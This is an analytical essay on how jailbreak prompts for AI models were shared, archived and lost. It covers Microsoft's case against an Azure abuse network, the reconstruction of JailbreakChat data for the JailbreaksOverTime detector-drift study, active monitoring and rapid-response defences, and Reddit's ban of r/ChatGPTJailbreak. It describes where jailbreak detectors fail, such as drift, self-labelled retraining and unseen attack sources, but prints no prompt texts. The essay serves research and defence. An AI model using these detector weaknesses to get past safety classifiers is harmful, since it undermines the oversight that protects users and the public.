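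GitHub's removal count is a poor measure of how many different projects it has removed. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* attributes a record total mainly to a few bulk complaints against projects with many forks. If Harbour Cook had 200 forks, one successful complaint could add 201 repositories to the count.

Nothing public shows that a DMCA notice led to the removal of de3u. Microsoft's lawsuit includes claims under that law, but GitHub can also remove repositories for breaking its terms of service, and these removals need not appear among the published copyright notices. Microsoft, the plaintiff, has owned GitHub since 2018, so its subsidiary hosted part of the evidence.

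### Deletion after the seizure

Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* explains that Microsoft filed its first complaint under seal. The court issued a temporary restraining order and later a preliminary injunction, allowing Microsoft to seize a domain it considered essential to the operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that the filings became public on 10 January 2025. Microsoft announced the case the same day.

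The defendants seem to have noticed the seizure before that. Kowatek quotes a filing in which Microsoft alleged that, after losing the domain, they tried to delete "certain Rentry.org pages", de3u's GitHub repository and parts of the proxy network. The original article appeared on 11 January, so any such attempts happened within about three weeks of the lawsuit. Microsoft did not repeat the allegation in its amended complaint.

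It is not clear who removed the GitHub repository. Microsoft's allegation suggests that the repository's owner tried to remove it, while TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* reports that the lawsuit led to the removal of both a repository and a website. Both accounts could be true if the owner removed the repository in response to the lawsuit. GitHub might also have disabled it before or after the owner tried and failed to delete it. In any of these cases, the repository would have been unavailable in mid-January.

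Microsoft redirected the seized domain's traffic to its own server, known as a sinkhole. Computers trying to reach the domain contacted that server instead, which could give Microsoft's investigators each visitor's network address and the time of the request. A sinkhole collects information only about new connections, so it does not recover what was on the old server.

For older evidence, Microsoft needed help from the companies that hosted the tools. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that Microsoft had also obtained expedited discovery, which lets a party demand records earlier than usual in a lawsuit, and steps to preserve evidence at the hosting locations it had identified. If a host copied its data before the defendants heard of the seizure, later deletions would have done little harm to the case, but a host that received the order afterwards might have had only backups and access logs.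 The public accounts do not give the order of events or list what the hosts kept.

The amended complaint asks for an injunction to secure the remaining infrastructure, including its software, "outside of the control of Defendants". In a separate 2026 case against two malware operations, Microsoft's *Amadey StealC* describes a more explicit request that registries and registrars isolate and preserve the material associated with the domains until the dispute ends, which is a different task from taking the sites offline.

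### The outcome to date

The seizure clearly disrupted the group, at least for a while. But Microsoft had already cancelled and replaced the stolen keys it knew about, and it says this stopped their use after September 2024. The amended complaint alleges that related communications continued until at least January 2025; its text has the word "DATE" after the month, apparently a placeholder for the exact day. Neither Microsoft nor the press accounts measure how much abuse the seizure itself prevented.

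No final judgment has been found. In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and other countries. Microsoft's 2026 summary of its cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, describes the seizure but mentions no judgment or arrests. Because the summary reports arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another, it would probably have included similar results here if Microsoft had known of any.

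The same summary calls the operation FizzDogg, a name that does not appear in the amended complaint. The lawsuit's title uses "Azure Abuse Network", its racketeering claim uses "Azure Abuse Enterprise", and Microsoft's earlier announcement uses Storm-2139. A researcher who searched for only one of these names could easily miss later news of the case.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot examine

Seizing the domain helped Microsoft investigate, but it closed the site to users and to independent researchers, who could no longer record its pages or test whether the service worked. Web archives may have snapshots of some public pages, but these would not include the traffic Microsoft collected or the records hosts supplied to it.

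Microsoft also left the prompts and generated images out of its filings to limit their spread, and did not name the celebrities in the images. Omitting the images is easy to justify, because the alleged victims had not consented to sexual pictures of themselves and putting those pictures in a public court record would have harmed them further. Some of the prompts could also have identified the victims or helped other people make similar images.

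Outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's description of the evidence. They can't check how many of the thousands of images came from different prompts, or whether de3u's users shared a few successful prompts or each wrote their own. They also can't compare the prompts with those on forums or in JailbreakHub, which might have shown whether any were brought from elsewhere. The defendants could challenge the evidence in court, but if they never appear, it may never be tested publicly.

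Microsoft could have published the code's commit identifiers and content hashes without publishing the code itself. Anyone with a copy of de3u could then have checked whether it matched the one in the case, and it would have been much easier to assess how the versions of the proxy were related. This would have carried some risk, because people can also use an identifier to search for surviving copies. Hashes would be less suitable for the prompts, because someone could guess the likely wordings of a short prompt, hash them and look for a match.

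## Rebuilding a defunct prompt site from web archives, 2025

JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreak prompts, left a fuller public record than de3u. According to Fortune (2023), Alex Albert created it in early 2023 and filled it with original prompts as well as ones from Reddit and other forums. Visitors could add prompts and try other people's. The site has since closed, but in April 2025 Piet and colleagues reported recovering ten months of its voting history from the Wayback Machine.

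The researchers used this history to build JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset for testing how well detectors perform as jailbreak prompts change. Such a test needs examples for every day, but the archive had none for many days and didn't record how often people used each prompt. They filled both gaps with estimates, so the dataset is only partly a record of what happened in 2023.

### What the snapshots preserved

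The Wayback Machine had saved JailbreakChat's vote data as well as the pages visitors saw. The data listed each prompt's upvotes, downvotes and dates in machine-readable form. Piet and colleagues collected 188 snapshots of this data, dated between 26 February and 27 December 2023.

That period has 305 days, so at least 117 have no snapshot. The true number is higher because some days have several snapshots. The series also misses the start of the site's history. The paper cites a home page snapshot from 20 February, six days before the first vote counts.

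Comparing consecutive snapshots can narrow down when a prompt appeared or was removed. If a prompt is missing from the 3 May snapshot and present in the 8 May one, somebody probably added it between those dates. But a prompt that appeared on 4 May and was gone by 7 May would be in neither snapshot.

Votes are a rough guide to how well a prompt worked. Users could change their votes at any time, and a total doesn't show which version of ChatGPT each voter had tried. JailbreakChat also listed the prompts with the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) first, so a popular prompt could gain votes partly because it was easy to find.

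In the launch note on Product Hunt's *Jailbreak Chat* page, the creator describes the site as open source. Someone with the code could rebuild the site's functions, but would still need the snapshots for the votes that people cast after its release.

Piet and colleagues left out prompts that needed several turns of conversation or had no blank for a payload. Their count of 76 distinct prompts therefore covers only reusable, single-message prompts, not everything the site listed.

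### From votes to simulated use

To estimate votes on days without a snapshot, the researchers assumed that a prompt's total changed at a steady rate between snapshots. If a prompt had 100 net votes in one snapshot and 150 ten days later, the assumed gain is 5 votes a day, so the estimate for day four is 100 + 4 × 5 = 120. The researchers averaged their estimates over each whole day, which would change this figure slightly. The true total on day four could still have been 100 if all 50 votes arrived on day nine, after a mention on a popular forum.

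They then simulated two kinds of user. Novices choose prompts in proportion to each prompt's net votes, because well-known prompts are easy to find. Experienced users follow trends, so they choose prompts in proportion to the votes each prompt is gaining per day. Neither picks a prompt if the relevant number is zero or negative.

Suppose that on day four prompt A's only competitor is prompt B, which has 40 votes and is gaining 15 a day.

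| | Net votes | Votes gained per day | Chance that a novice chooses it | Chance that an experienced user chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 120 | 5 | 120 ÷ 160 = 75% | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |
| Prompt B | 40 | 15 | 40 ÷ 160 = 25% | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |

For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts, treating each choice as equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user. Prompts A and B would each have a 50% chance of being drawn each time, so each would appear about five times. If novices made 80% of the choices, A's chance would rise to 65%. The researchers assumed the equal split, and it can't be checked from the vote counts.

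This procedure produced 3,000 uses. Ten a day for 305 days would be 3,050, so the total is either rounded or omits a few days. Two of the 76 prompts had no chance of being selected, so at most 74 texts account for the 3,000 uses, an average of about 40 each. The researchers gave each use a different payload.

These uses were simulated, not observed. Only the data from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, fits the abstract's description of the dataset as "timestamped real user interactions". WildChat supplied 19,650 harmless prompts, and the researchers found 54 jailbreak prompts among its conversations. The other jailbreak prompts came from the simulation, forum posts and prompt-sharing sites.

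The simulation also discards each prompt's early history. Piet and colleagues treated a prompt as first appearing on its "peak day", the day it received the most net votes. If a prompt was posted on 1 March, gained a vote or two a day, and suddenly became popular on 10 May, nobody in the simulation would use it before 10 May.

Some prompts appear to have circulated before their peak days. The 18 JailbreakHub entries that the researchers dropped for inconsistent dates began like prompts on JailbreakChat but were posted before those prompts' peak days. Some may have been different prompts with the same opening. The others were probably early copies, which a historian would want to keep and use to set an earlier start date.

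### Relabelling the JailbreakHub prompts

The remaining jailbreak prompts came from JailbreakHub. Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 entries that they describe as jailbreak prompts, more than twice the 1,405 that Shen and colleagues reported. They may have used a larger version of the data, but they don't explain the difference. After removing duplicates by source and date, they had 2,674 entries, which they sorted into three groups.

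| Group | Entries | How the researchers sorted them | Reusable jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios from FlowGPT | 1,036 | Excluded by keywords and text patterns | 0 |
| Entries with phrases typical of reusable prompts | 318 | Found by text patterns, then checked by hand | 223 |
| All others | 1,320 | Labelled by hand | 715 |
| Total | 2,674 | | 938 |

The groups add up correctly, but the number of reusable prompts doesn't match the paper's total of 900. Subtracting the 18 entries with inconsistent dates leaves 920, still 20 too many. The total may be rounded, since the paper gives about 3,900 jailbreak prompts for the whole dataset, or the researchers may have made another exclusion that they didn't report.

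On any of these counts, only about a third of the entries were reusable jailbreak prompts. Many of the excluded texts were long role-play stories written to get one particular kind of explicit content. These are hard to combine with another payload but can still be jailbreak prompts, so the counts don't show that Shen and colleagues mislabelled the other two thirds.

Other exclusions do point to labelling errors. The categories for the hand-labelled group included harmful requests without any jailbreak, harmless or borderline prompts, and instructions for using a prompt. The paper does not give a count for each category, so the error rate in the original labels is unknown. The keyword search could also have removed some reusable prompts from FlowGPT, because the researchers did not report checking all 1,036 by hand.

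A count of jailbreak prompts therefore depends heavily on how "jailbreak" is defined. Shen and colleagues wanted to know what people shared as jailbreaks, so it was sensible to start with users' labels. But a detector trained on the same labels could learn to block ordinary role-play.

### Detector drift in the 2023 data

Drift is a gradual change in the prompts a detector receives, and it can make the detector less accurate. Piet and colleagues measured drift by training a detector once and never updating it. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

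That increase may depend on only a few prompts. A 28-day period contains about 280 simulated uses and about 80 JailbreakHub prompts, if those were evenly spread. A rate of 5.5% would then mean about 20 missed messages, most of which could come from a single popular prompt that the detector failed to recognise. The peak-day rule may also exaggerate the drift, because a prompt that was already circulating in March can count as new in September.

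Over the whole test period, the fixed detector missed about 4.2% of jailbreak prompts when the researchers set it to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the miss rate to 0.3%.

The low false positive rate matters because jailbreak prompts are rare in ordinary use. The researchers found 54 in WildChat, or about 27 in every 10,000 prompts. This is a minimum, since they read only prompts that had produced a response flagged as harmful. At that frequency, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would raise about 100 false alarms for every 27 jailbreak prompts, compared with about ten at 0.1%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a detector's false positive rate can change when the detector moves from curated prompts to real traffic, even at the same threshold.

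At the end of each week, the detector labels that week's prompts as jailbreak or harmless. The researchers treat those labels as correct, add the prompts to the training data, and train a new detector for the following week. No one labels prompts by hand after the first month. This method worked as well as retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

The method works only if the detector already recognises most uses of a new prompt, because the next version learns from the detector's labels. If people send a new jailbreak prompt 100 times and the detector catches only five, the next version learns from 95 examples wrongly labelled harmless.

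Starting with too few human labels had a similar effect. The table shows false negative rates with the false positive rate set at 0.3%.

| Initial human-labelled data | Retraining | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

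With one week of initial data, retraining the detector every two months on its own labels was no better than not retraining it. Retraining weekly on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, which was also meant to save money, didn't help either. The detector then missed 2.2% of jailbreak prompts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.0% without retraining.

The way the researchers assembled the dataset may also partly explain the good results. The simulation repeats the same texts, so a detector that learns a prompt in one week will often see it again. Nearly all the jailbreak prompts come from different sources than the harmless ones, and most of them carry a harmful payload that the researchers added. A detector could do well partly by recognising a source's style or the payload.

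Tests of jailbreak detectors often overstate how well they work on new collections of prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained detectors on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, then compared ordinary testing with testing on a dataset absent from training. Ordinary testing gave scores 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on AUC, which measures how reliably a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts. A program could also tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector can easily learn the quirks of a particular collection instead of what jailbreak prompts have in common.

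Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or change their prompts to avoid it. Their figures therefore measure how well a detector worked as jailbreak prompts changed in 2023, and would probably be worse against people who deliberately tested it.

### Recognising a prompt by its effect

To find prompts too unfamiliar for the retrained detector, the researchers developed a method called active monitoring. It tests whether a prompt makes a model answer many kinds of harmful request, regardless of the prompt's wording.

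A moderation program first checks the model's response to a user's message. If the response is harmful, another model separates the jailbreak prompt from the payload. The monitor then combines the prompt with ten known payloads, each from a different category of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B. If the responses contain at least five categories of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak.

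Counting categories helps exclude prompts written for one purpose. For example, a long story about violence may lead the model to ignore every new payload and continue the story. All ten responses may be harmful, but they belong to one category, so the prompt scores one. A reusable prompt that gets responses about violence, fraud and five other subjects scores seven.

The monitor detected 95.9% of the jailbreak prompts that had produced a harmful response, with a false positive rate of 1%. (The paper's introduction mislabels the false negative rate, 4.1%, as the true positive rate.) The monitor detected 81.5% of all jailbreak prompts, including unsuccessful ones. The retrained detector missed only 0.2% on the same data at the same false positive rate.

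The monitor did better on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of automatically generated attack that were not in the dataset. Among attacks that produced harmful responses, it caught 51% of AutoDAN prompts and 79% of GCG prompts, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. The test's 2,800 messages contained only 56 different attack texts, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,800 different texts. Most of the monitor's failures occurred because it could not separate a payload from nonsensical text.

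A shared effect doesn't prove that two prompts have a common origin. A role-playing story and a string of meaningless characters could both score seven even if different people wrote them independently. Conversely, a copy that omits one essential sentence may score zero even though its wording is almost identical to the original's.

The score also depends on the model used for testing, since a prompt that works on ChatGPT may fail on Mistral-7B. Piet and colleagues found that the monitor's performance stayed constant across their dataset, but they used the same test model throughout.

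Still, this method could help a collector find a reworded or translated copy that edit-distance similarity would miss, although the collector would need to check the wording, dates and accounts. Separating prompts from payloads would also make counting easier, and it worked in 95% of the researchers' tests.

### Blocking variants from a few examples

A defender may need much less of a prompt's history than a historian does. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested how well a detector could block an attack strategy given one successful example.

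They used six published strategies. For each, they asked a language model to write up to 1,000 similar attacks with different payloads, then trained a detector on these and on harmless prompts. They tested the detector on new attacks of the same form and on altered forms, such as the same strategy with a different code or setting.

After one example of each strategy, the attacks' success rate fell more than 240-fold for the original forms and more than 15-fold for the altered ones. Much of this improvement came from the machine-written variants. Without them, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, versus about 1.3% when the detector trained on the full set. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

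The researchers also tried text-matching rules that a model wrote from the same examples. Rules written from just one example cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. But rules that depend on particular words are easier to avoid, and these lost more of their effectiveness on altered forms of the attacks than the trained detector did.

If one surviving copy is enough to block a strategy, losing the others may not matter much to a defender. But the machine-written variants cannot replace the lost copies for someone tracing a prompt family. If a collector archived those variants without labelling them, 1,000 texts that nobody had posted could look like the work of a large community.

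These results come from a laboratory test in which the researchers chose the altered forms themselves, whereas real attackers can keep changing a prompt until one version works. Peng and colleagues also point out that somebody has to notice the first example quickly, and that rapid response is a poor defence when a single harmful answer could cause great damage.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended its Claude Fable 5 model after a reported jailbreak prompted a US export control directive. According to Clubic's *Fable 5 est de retour avec (encore) de nouveaux garde-fous* (2026), the model returned on 1 July with new safety classifiers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases".

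In a June statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic called the reported technique "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for finding flaws in a particular body of code. JailbreaksOverTime would have excluded it because nobody could combine it with an arbitrary payload. Katie Moussouris, a security expert also quoted by Willison, argued that the requests were ordinary defensive work and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing software. The number of blocked attempts alone can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the classifier stops.

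### Newer results on drift

Operators usually don't know straight away that a detector is missing new prompts, because nobody has labelled the new traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that uses the detector's scores instead of labels. For each possible score, it compares the share of earlier prompts that scored above it with the share of the latest 100 or 200 that did, and it raises an alarm if the largest gap is too big. For example, if 10% of the earlier prompts scored above 0.5 and 40% of the latest ones did, the gap at 0.5 is 0.3.

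It detected 86.8% of the changes across 800 test runs, after about 40 prompts on average when it used the latest 100 scores. However, each run switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so an alarm could mean that attacks had arrived rather than that the detector had become less accurate. Leong did not arrange the 292 public jailbreak prompts in the "temporal" test by date, so the results, unlike the 2023 data, don't show how a detector's accuracy changes from month to month.

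In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a series of attacks came from outside the known sources. Their program measures how unusual the last ten prompts would be for each known source. It raises an alarm only if the closest source stays a poor match for three prompts in a row. This rule detected 45.8% of unfamiliar sources, while a program that used the whole history detected 64.8%.

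Qian and colleagues use "source" to mean an attack method applied to a particular model, not an author or website, which could mislead someone trying to trace prompts. The program might report a new source when the same person tries a new method, and report nothing when someone new copies an old one.

Other systems add new attacks to a detector's records or training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags unfamiliar prompts and learns from them, reaching its best defence after a median of two updates. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches public datasets and papers for new jailbreaks at regular intervals, for example weekly or monthly. It chooses datasets partly by popularity and extracts their prompts automatically. This is risky because a popular dataset can contain many entries that don't suit a detector's purpose, as the relabelling of JailbreakHub shows.

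*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from everyday use. It describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its detector. Once staff confirm a new threat, the system writes about 4,000 training examples, retrains the detector and tests the result. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

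Those times exclude the search for new threats. Ming and colleagues consider automatic discovery of jailbreaks unreliable, so Sangfor's staff look for new techniques in customer reports, internal tests, research papers and security forums. They supply a description and at least 30 examples of each technique. If the only public copy of a prompt disappears within an hour, they may never find it, however quickly they could have updated the detector.

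## Community bans and the move to private channels, 2025–2026

On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum where members shared ways around the safety rules of AI models. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the forum had more than 229,000 members and received no warning. Shen and colleagues had collected 225 jailbreak prompts there in 2023, more than from their other two Reddit sources combined.

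The membership figure gives a rough idea of the forum's audience but is a poor guide to how many people wrote prompts. Anyone who joined in 2023 and never came back could still count as a member. Only 803 accounts in the whole JailbreakHub collection had shared a jailbreak prompt.

### Reddit's stated reason

Visitors to the forum's address found a notice that Reddit had banned it for violating Rule 8. In a copy of Reddit's rules from before the ban, Rule 8 read "Don't break the site or do anything that interferes with normal use of Reddit." The wording was probably the same in December, because Reddit (2025) left the content unchanged when it renamed its Content Policy "Reddit Rules" that January.

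The notice didn't explain how the forum had interfered with Reddit, and the company is not known to have said more. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that the prompts might have affected Reddit's agreements to share data with companies such as OpenAI. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion article, calls the ban a deliberate message to people who discuss bypassing safeguards. Neither offers evidence of what Reddit's staff intended.

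Reddit later clarified Rule 8 in an announcement about unregistered bots, automated account creation, scraping and stored copies of deleted posts. The announcement did not mention jailbreak prompts.

The ban was probably unusual. For July to December 2025, Reddit attributed 76.7% of its community bans to spam and 98.4% of the remainder to a lack of moderators. All other reasons accounted for about four bans in every 1,000. Reddit has not published how it classified this one.

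### X's new terms and the claim about GitHub

X, formerly Twitter, announced new terms of service two days before the Reddit ban. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compares them with the 2024 version. Under the new terms, from 15 January 2026, misuse includes attempts to bypass X's controls "including through 'jailbreaking'" and through prompt engineering or injection. The 2024 terms had no such clause.

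Anyone who relied on X's own summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), would have missed the change, because the closest description there is "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". The summary of the next revision, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), lists no change to the clause from 9 October 2026, but since the earlier summary left out a change, only the full terms could confirm that.

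The clause would cover someone who used a jailbreak prompt on Grok, the chatbot built into X, but it doesn't clearly forbid posting a prompt written for ChatGPT. It is therefore narrower than a ban on discussing jailbreaks. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of SpaceXSI, which now makes Grok, separately prohibits jailbreaking the company's systems.

PiunikaWeb also wrote that GitHub was removing repositories, and that Reddit, X and GitHub appeared to be coordinating their actions. It named no repository, date or takedown notice, and there is no known independent confirmation. GitHub may well have removed some jailbreak code that month, but its published copyright notices would not list every removal. The close timing of Reddit's ban and X's announcement is weak evidence that the companies acted together.

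### What a community ban removes

Reddit can "quarantine" a forum instead of banning it. Quarantine removes the forum from Reddit's search results and front page, and visitors see a warning before they enter (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, 2020). A ban makes the forum inaccessible and removes all its earlier posts.

After a ban, links to a forum from elsewhere also stop being useful. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes how Reddit banned four forums for content manipulation. A marketing company had built them to influence AI search tools, and it lost 240 posts, their comment threads and 474 citations in AI answers. For a jailbreak forum, the equivalent loss would include links from guides, research papers and other prompts.

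Suppose a member posts a prompt in March. In April somebody replies that the model now refuses it, and another member suggests a new opening. In May the author posts a revised version with a link to the old one. A person who saved only the May text has the latest prompt but can't tell who changed it, why, or what it replaced.

| Part of the thread | What it can show | What an archive of Reddit posts and comments may hold |
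|---|---|---|
| Date and account name | When and under which name the prompt appeared on Reddit | Both, if it copied the post in time |
| Replies | Who suggested a change | The text, if it copied the comments |
| Reports of failure | Roughly when a model began to refuse the prompt | Written reports, but often not screenshots |
| Link to an older version | That the author connected the two | The link, and the older post if it copied that too |
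| Later edits | Which wording was online on a given day | Often only the wording at the time of copying |
| Private messages | Changes that members discussed out of view | Nothing |

Failed attempts are especially hard to replace, because people have little reason to repost a prompt that doesn't work. A collection rebuilt from copies on other sites would therefore contain too high a share of successful prompts, making jailbreak prompts look more effective than they were.

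Archives can preserve a forum's posts long after a ban. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) used old Pushshift files, shared as torrents, to recover 8 million comments by 194,000 users in 15 forums that Reddit had closed in 2020. The recovered data included no comments from May or June of that year, because several forums had gone quiet or closed before Reddit announced the bans on 29 June. A forum's last post can therefore be weeks older than the announcement of its ban.

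Arctic Shift is a more promising source for r/ChatGPTJailbreak than the Wayback Machine, which may have little from the last months because of the block Reddit announced in August. However, no published check shows how much of this forum Arctic Shift holds.

### Who may collect the data

Until 2023, a researcher could study a banned forum with little help from Reddit. That year the company introduced new prices for its API, the interface programs use to request data. The change forced some popular apps to close and led to a protest in which more than 8,000 communities were private at the peak, according to *Reddit male fashion advice protest discord substack*, an article about one of them. Pushshift also closed to the public that year.

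Under Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, researchers must now request access to Reddit data and get approval before sharing it or using it to train an AI model. A team that wanted to train a jailbreak detector on Reddit posts, as Piet and colleagues did with JailbreakHub data, would need permission for the training and separate permission to give the posts to another team to check the result.

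The clarified Rule 8 also forbids programs from collecting data without permission, and from keeping or displaying content that its author has deleted. This protects people who regret what they posted. It doesn't clearly require anyone to destroy copies of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, because Reddit removed that forum, not the people who posted there. However, a researcher with an archived copy can't easily find out which of those people have since tried to delete their posts, because the forum's pages no longer open.

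Researchers who follow users to another platform face similar restrictions. X forbids scraping without written consent and sets damages of $15,000 for every million posts accessed in a day in breach of its terms. CryptoSlate notes that the 2024 terms already included these damages, and quotes the Knight First Amendment Institute's warning that X's terms "will stifle independent research". Telegram added an explicit ban on scraping on 3 February 2026, according to Open Terms Archive, which records changes to platforms' terms.

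Research is still possible with permission, but researchers who want to know whether a ban worked may have to ask the company that imposed it.

### What earlier bans achieved

The main argument for banning a jailbreak forum is that it makes working prompts harder for casual users to find. Someone who might have found one with a quick search now has to know where else to look, and may need an invitation. Prompt authors also lose readers who would have tested their work and suggested improvements.

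RoboRhythms argues that a ban only moves the activity to where it is harder to observe. It says AI companies then lose a free source of warnings about weaknesses in their models, and users' observations "fragment instead of accumulating". The article gives no figures for how many people moved or what they did afterwards.

Studies of earlier Reddit bans can help test parts of both arguments, although most of the banned communities were hateful or devoted to conspiracy theories. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both communities had set up their own public websites. The researchers compared each community's last 120 days on Reddit with its first 120 days after Reddit closed r/Incels or stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting.

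| | Users on Reddit | Users on new site | Posts and comments on Reddit | Posts and comments on new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2,954,705 | 2,670,797 |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,053 | 410,903 |

The site that replaced r/The_Donald had about half as many users as the subreddit, and the one that replaced r/Incels had about an eighth as many. Both also attracted fewer newcomers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report a significant drop in posting for both communities, yet the total number of posts on the Incels site was about 15% higher than on Reddit. Both can be true because one of their methods measures sudden change in daily activity at the time of the move, and activity can recover later.

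The average Incels user went from about 20 posts and comments on Reddit to 181 on the new site, mainly because the most active people moved. The researchers matched usernames across the platforms and found that individual migrants posted less than before. They matched 8,651 names for r/The_Donald but only 286 for r/Incels, and would have missed anyone who chose a new name.

Some evidence also suggests that making a forum harder to find reduces recruitment. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) cites an earlier study in which quarantines sharply reduced the number of people joining the affected forums, while existing members changed little. A quarantine leaves every post in place, so this result bears more directly on the effect of making a forum harder to find than any study of a full ban.

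Most regular users of a banned forum stay on Reddit, according to Cima and colleagues. They followed 16,540 people who had commented every month in at least one of the 15 banned forums and had also been active elsewhere on the site. In the seven months after the ban, 2,577 of them (15.6%) posted no comments. The group's comments in other forums fell by about a third, from 8.2 million to 5.6 million. Some of these people would have left or lost interest anyway, but a before-and-after comparison of the same users can't show how many.

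Findings on users' behaviour conflict. Cima and colleagues found that those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic. They measured toxicity with a program that scores offensive language. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022), which covers r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, reports a 68% average rise among users who were also active on fringe sites. These figures matter less for jailbreak prompts, many of which contain no offensive language.

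Ahmed's own study supports the displacement argument more strongly. It counts posts and comments in related communities on Voat, a Reddit-like site with looser rules, in the 90 days before and after each ban.

| Banned Reddit forum | Voat activity before | Voat activity after |
|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate | 180 | 46,750 |
| GreatAwakening | 3,727 | 36,051 |
| CringeAnarchy | 369 | 2,048 |

These increases are large, but they measure posts and comments, so they don't show how many people moved. Activity related to CringeAnarchy had also begun to rise shortly before its ban.

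Ahmed found that how much people talk about migration is a poor measure of how much migration occurs. After the FatPeopleHate ban, the share of Voat posts and comments about moving between platforms fell from 3.81% to 0.56%, but total activity grew so much that their estimated number rose from about seven to about 260. Only 20% of the posts flagged by a keyword search were about migration, and it missed 87% of those that were. A search for "moving to Discord" after the r/ChatGPTJailbreak ban could have similar problems.

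New arrivals can also change the platform they join. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) reports that the average toxicity score in Voat's general forums about doubled, from 0.12 to 0.25, as banned Reddit communities arrived up to September 2018. The score levelled off after another large ban that month. Few newcomers became central members, so a small number of influential arrivals does not explain the increase.

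### How far this applies to jailbreak prompts

A hateful forum does much of its harm through continual posting, so a large fall in activity reduces that harm. Jailbreak prompts are different because any number of people can use one saved copy. Even if a ban halves the number of users, the most effective prompts may still be available to everyone who wants them.

Prompts can stop working when a company updates its model, as Shen and colleagues found with the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, so a community needs people who keep testing and revising them. A ban that drives most of these people away could slow this work, but it might have little effect if the few who move are the most active, as they were in the r/The_Donald and r/Incels migrations. None of the studies measured how many prompts a community produced, how well they worked or how often people misused them.

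The moderators of r/The_Donald set up their backup site in 2019, after a quarantine, and promoted it on Reddit for months. Former members of r/Incels organised their move through Discord. If r/ChatGPTJailbreak's moderators really had no warning, they had less chance to direct members elsewhere, and more of those members may have drifted away or scattered.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose their two communities partly because both had moved to public websites. They point out that a loose network of private channels would have been harder to study, technically and ethically. Their finding that numbers fall after a move may also hold for private channels, because newcomers have more trouble finding them, but the study did not test this.

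### Where the users went

By December 2026, no published study had counted former r/ChatGPTJailbreak members on any other platform. PiunikaWeb wrote within hours of the ban that Discord servers were "filling up with displaced Reddit users" and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It named no server and gave no numbers. The account is plausible but anecdotal, and it came too early to show whether anybody stayed on the new platforms.

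Discord was already an important place for sharing jailbreaks before the ban. *PrompTrend* (2025), a project that monitors online communities for new attacks, first found 42.9% of its collected jailbreaks on Discord. A Discord server that had many jailbreak prompts in January 2026 may have had just as many in November 2025, so its activity alone is not evidence that users moved there after the ban.

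An earlier move from Reddit to Discord drew only a tiny share of a forum's members. During the 2023 protest over API prices, the moderators of r/malefashionadvice made the forum private and directed people to Discord. The Express Tribune's *Reddit communities move to Discord after protests* (2023) reports that the forum had five million users and the Discord server just over 2,000, or about 0.04%. The same share of r/ChatGPTJailbreak would be about 90 people. The real number could be far higher, because jailbreak prompts are harder to find elsewhere than fashion advice, and because the fashion forum was closed in protest and could reopen.

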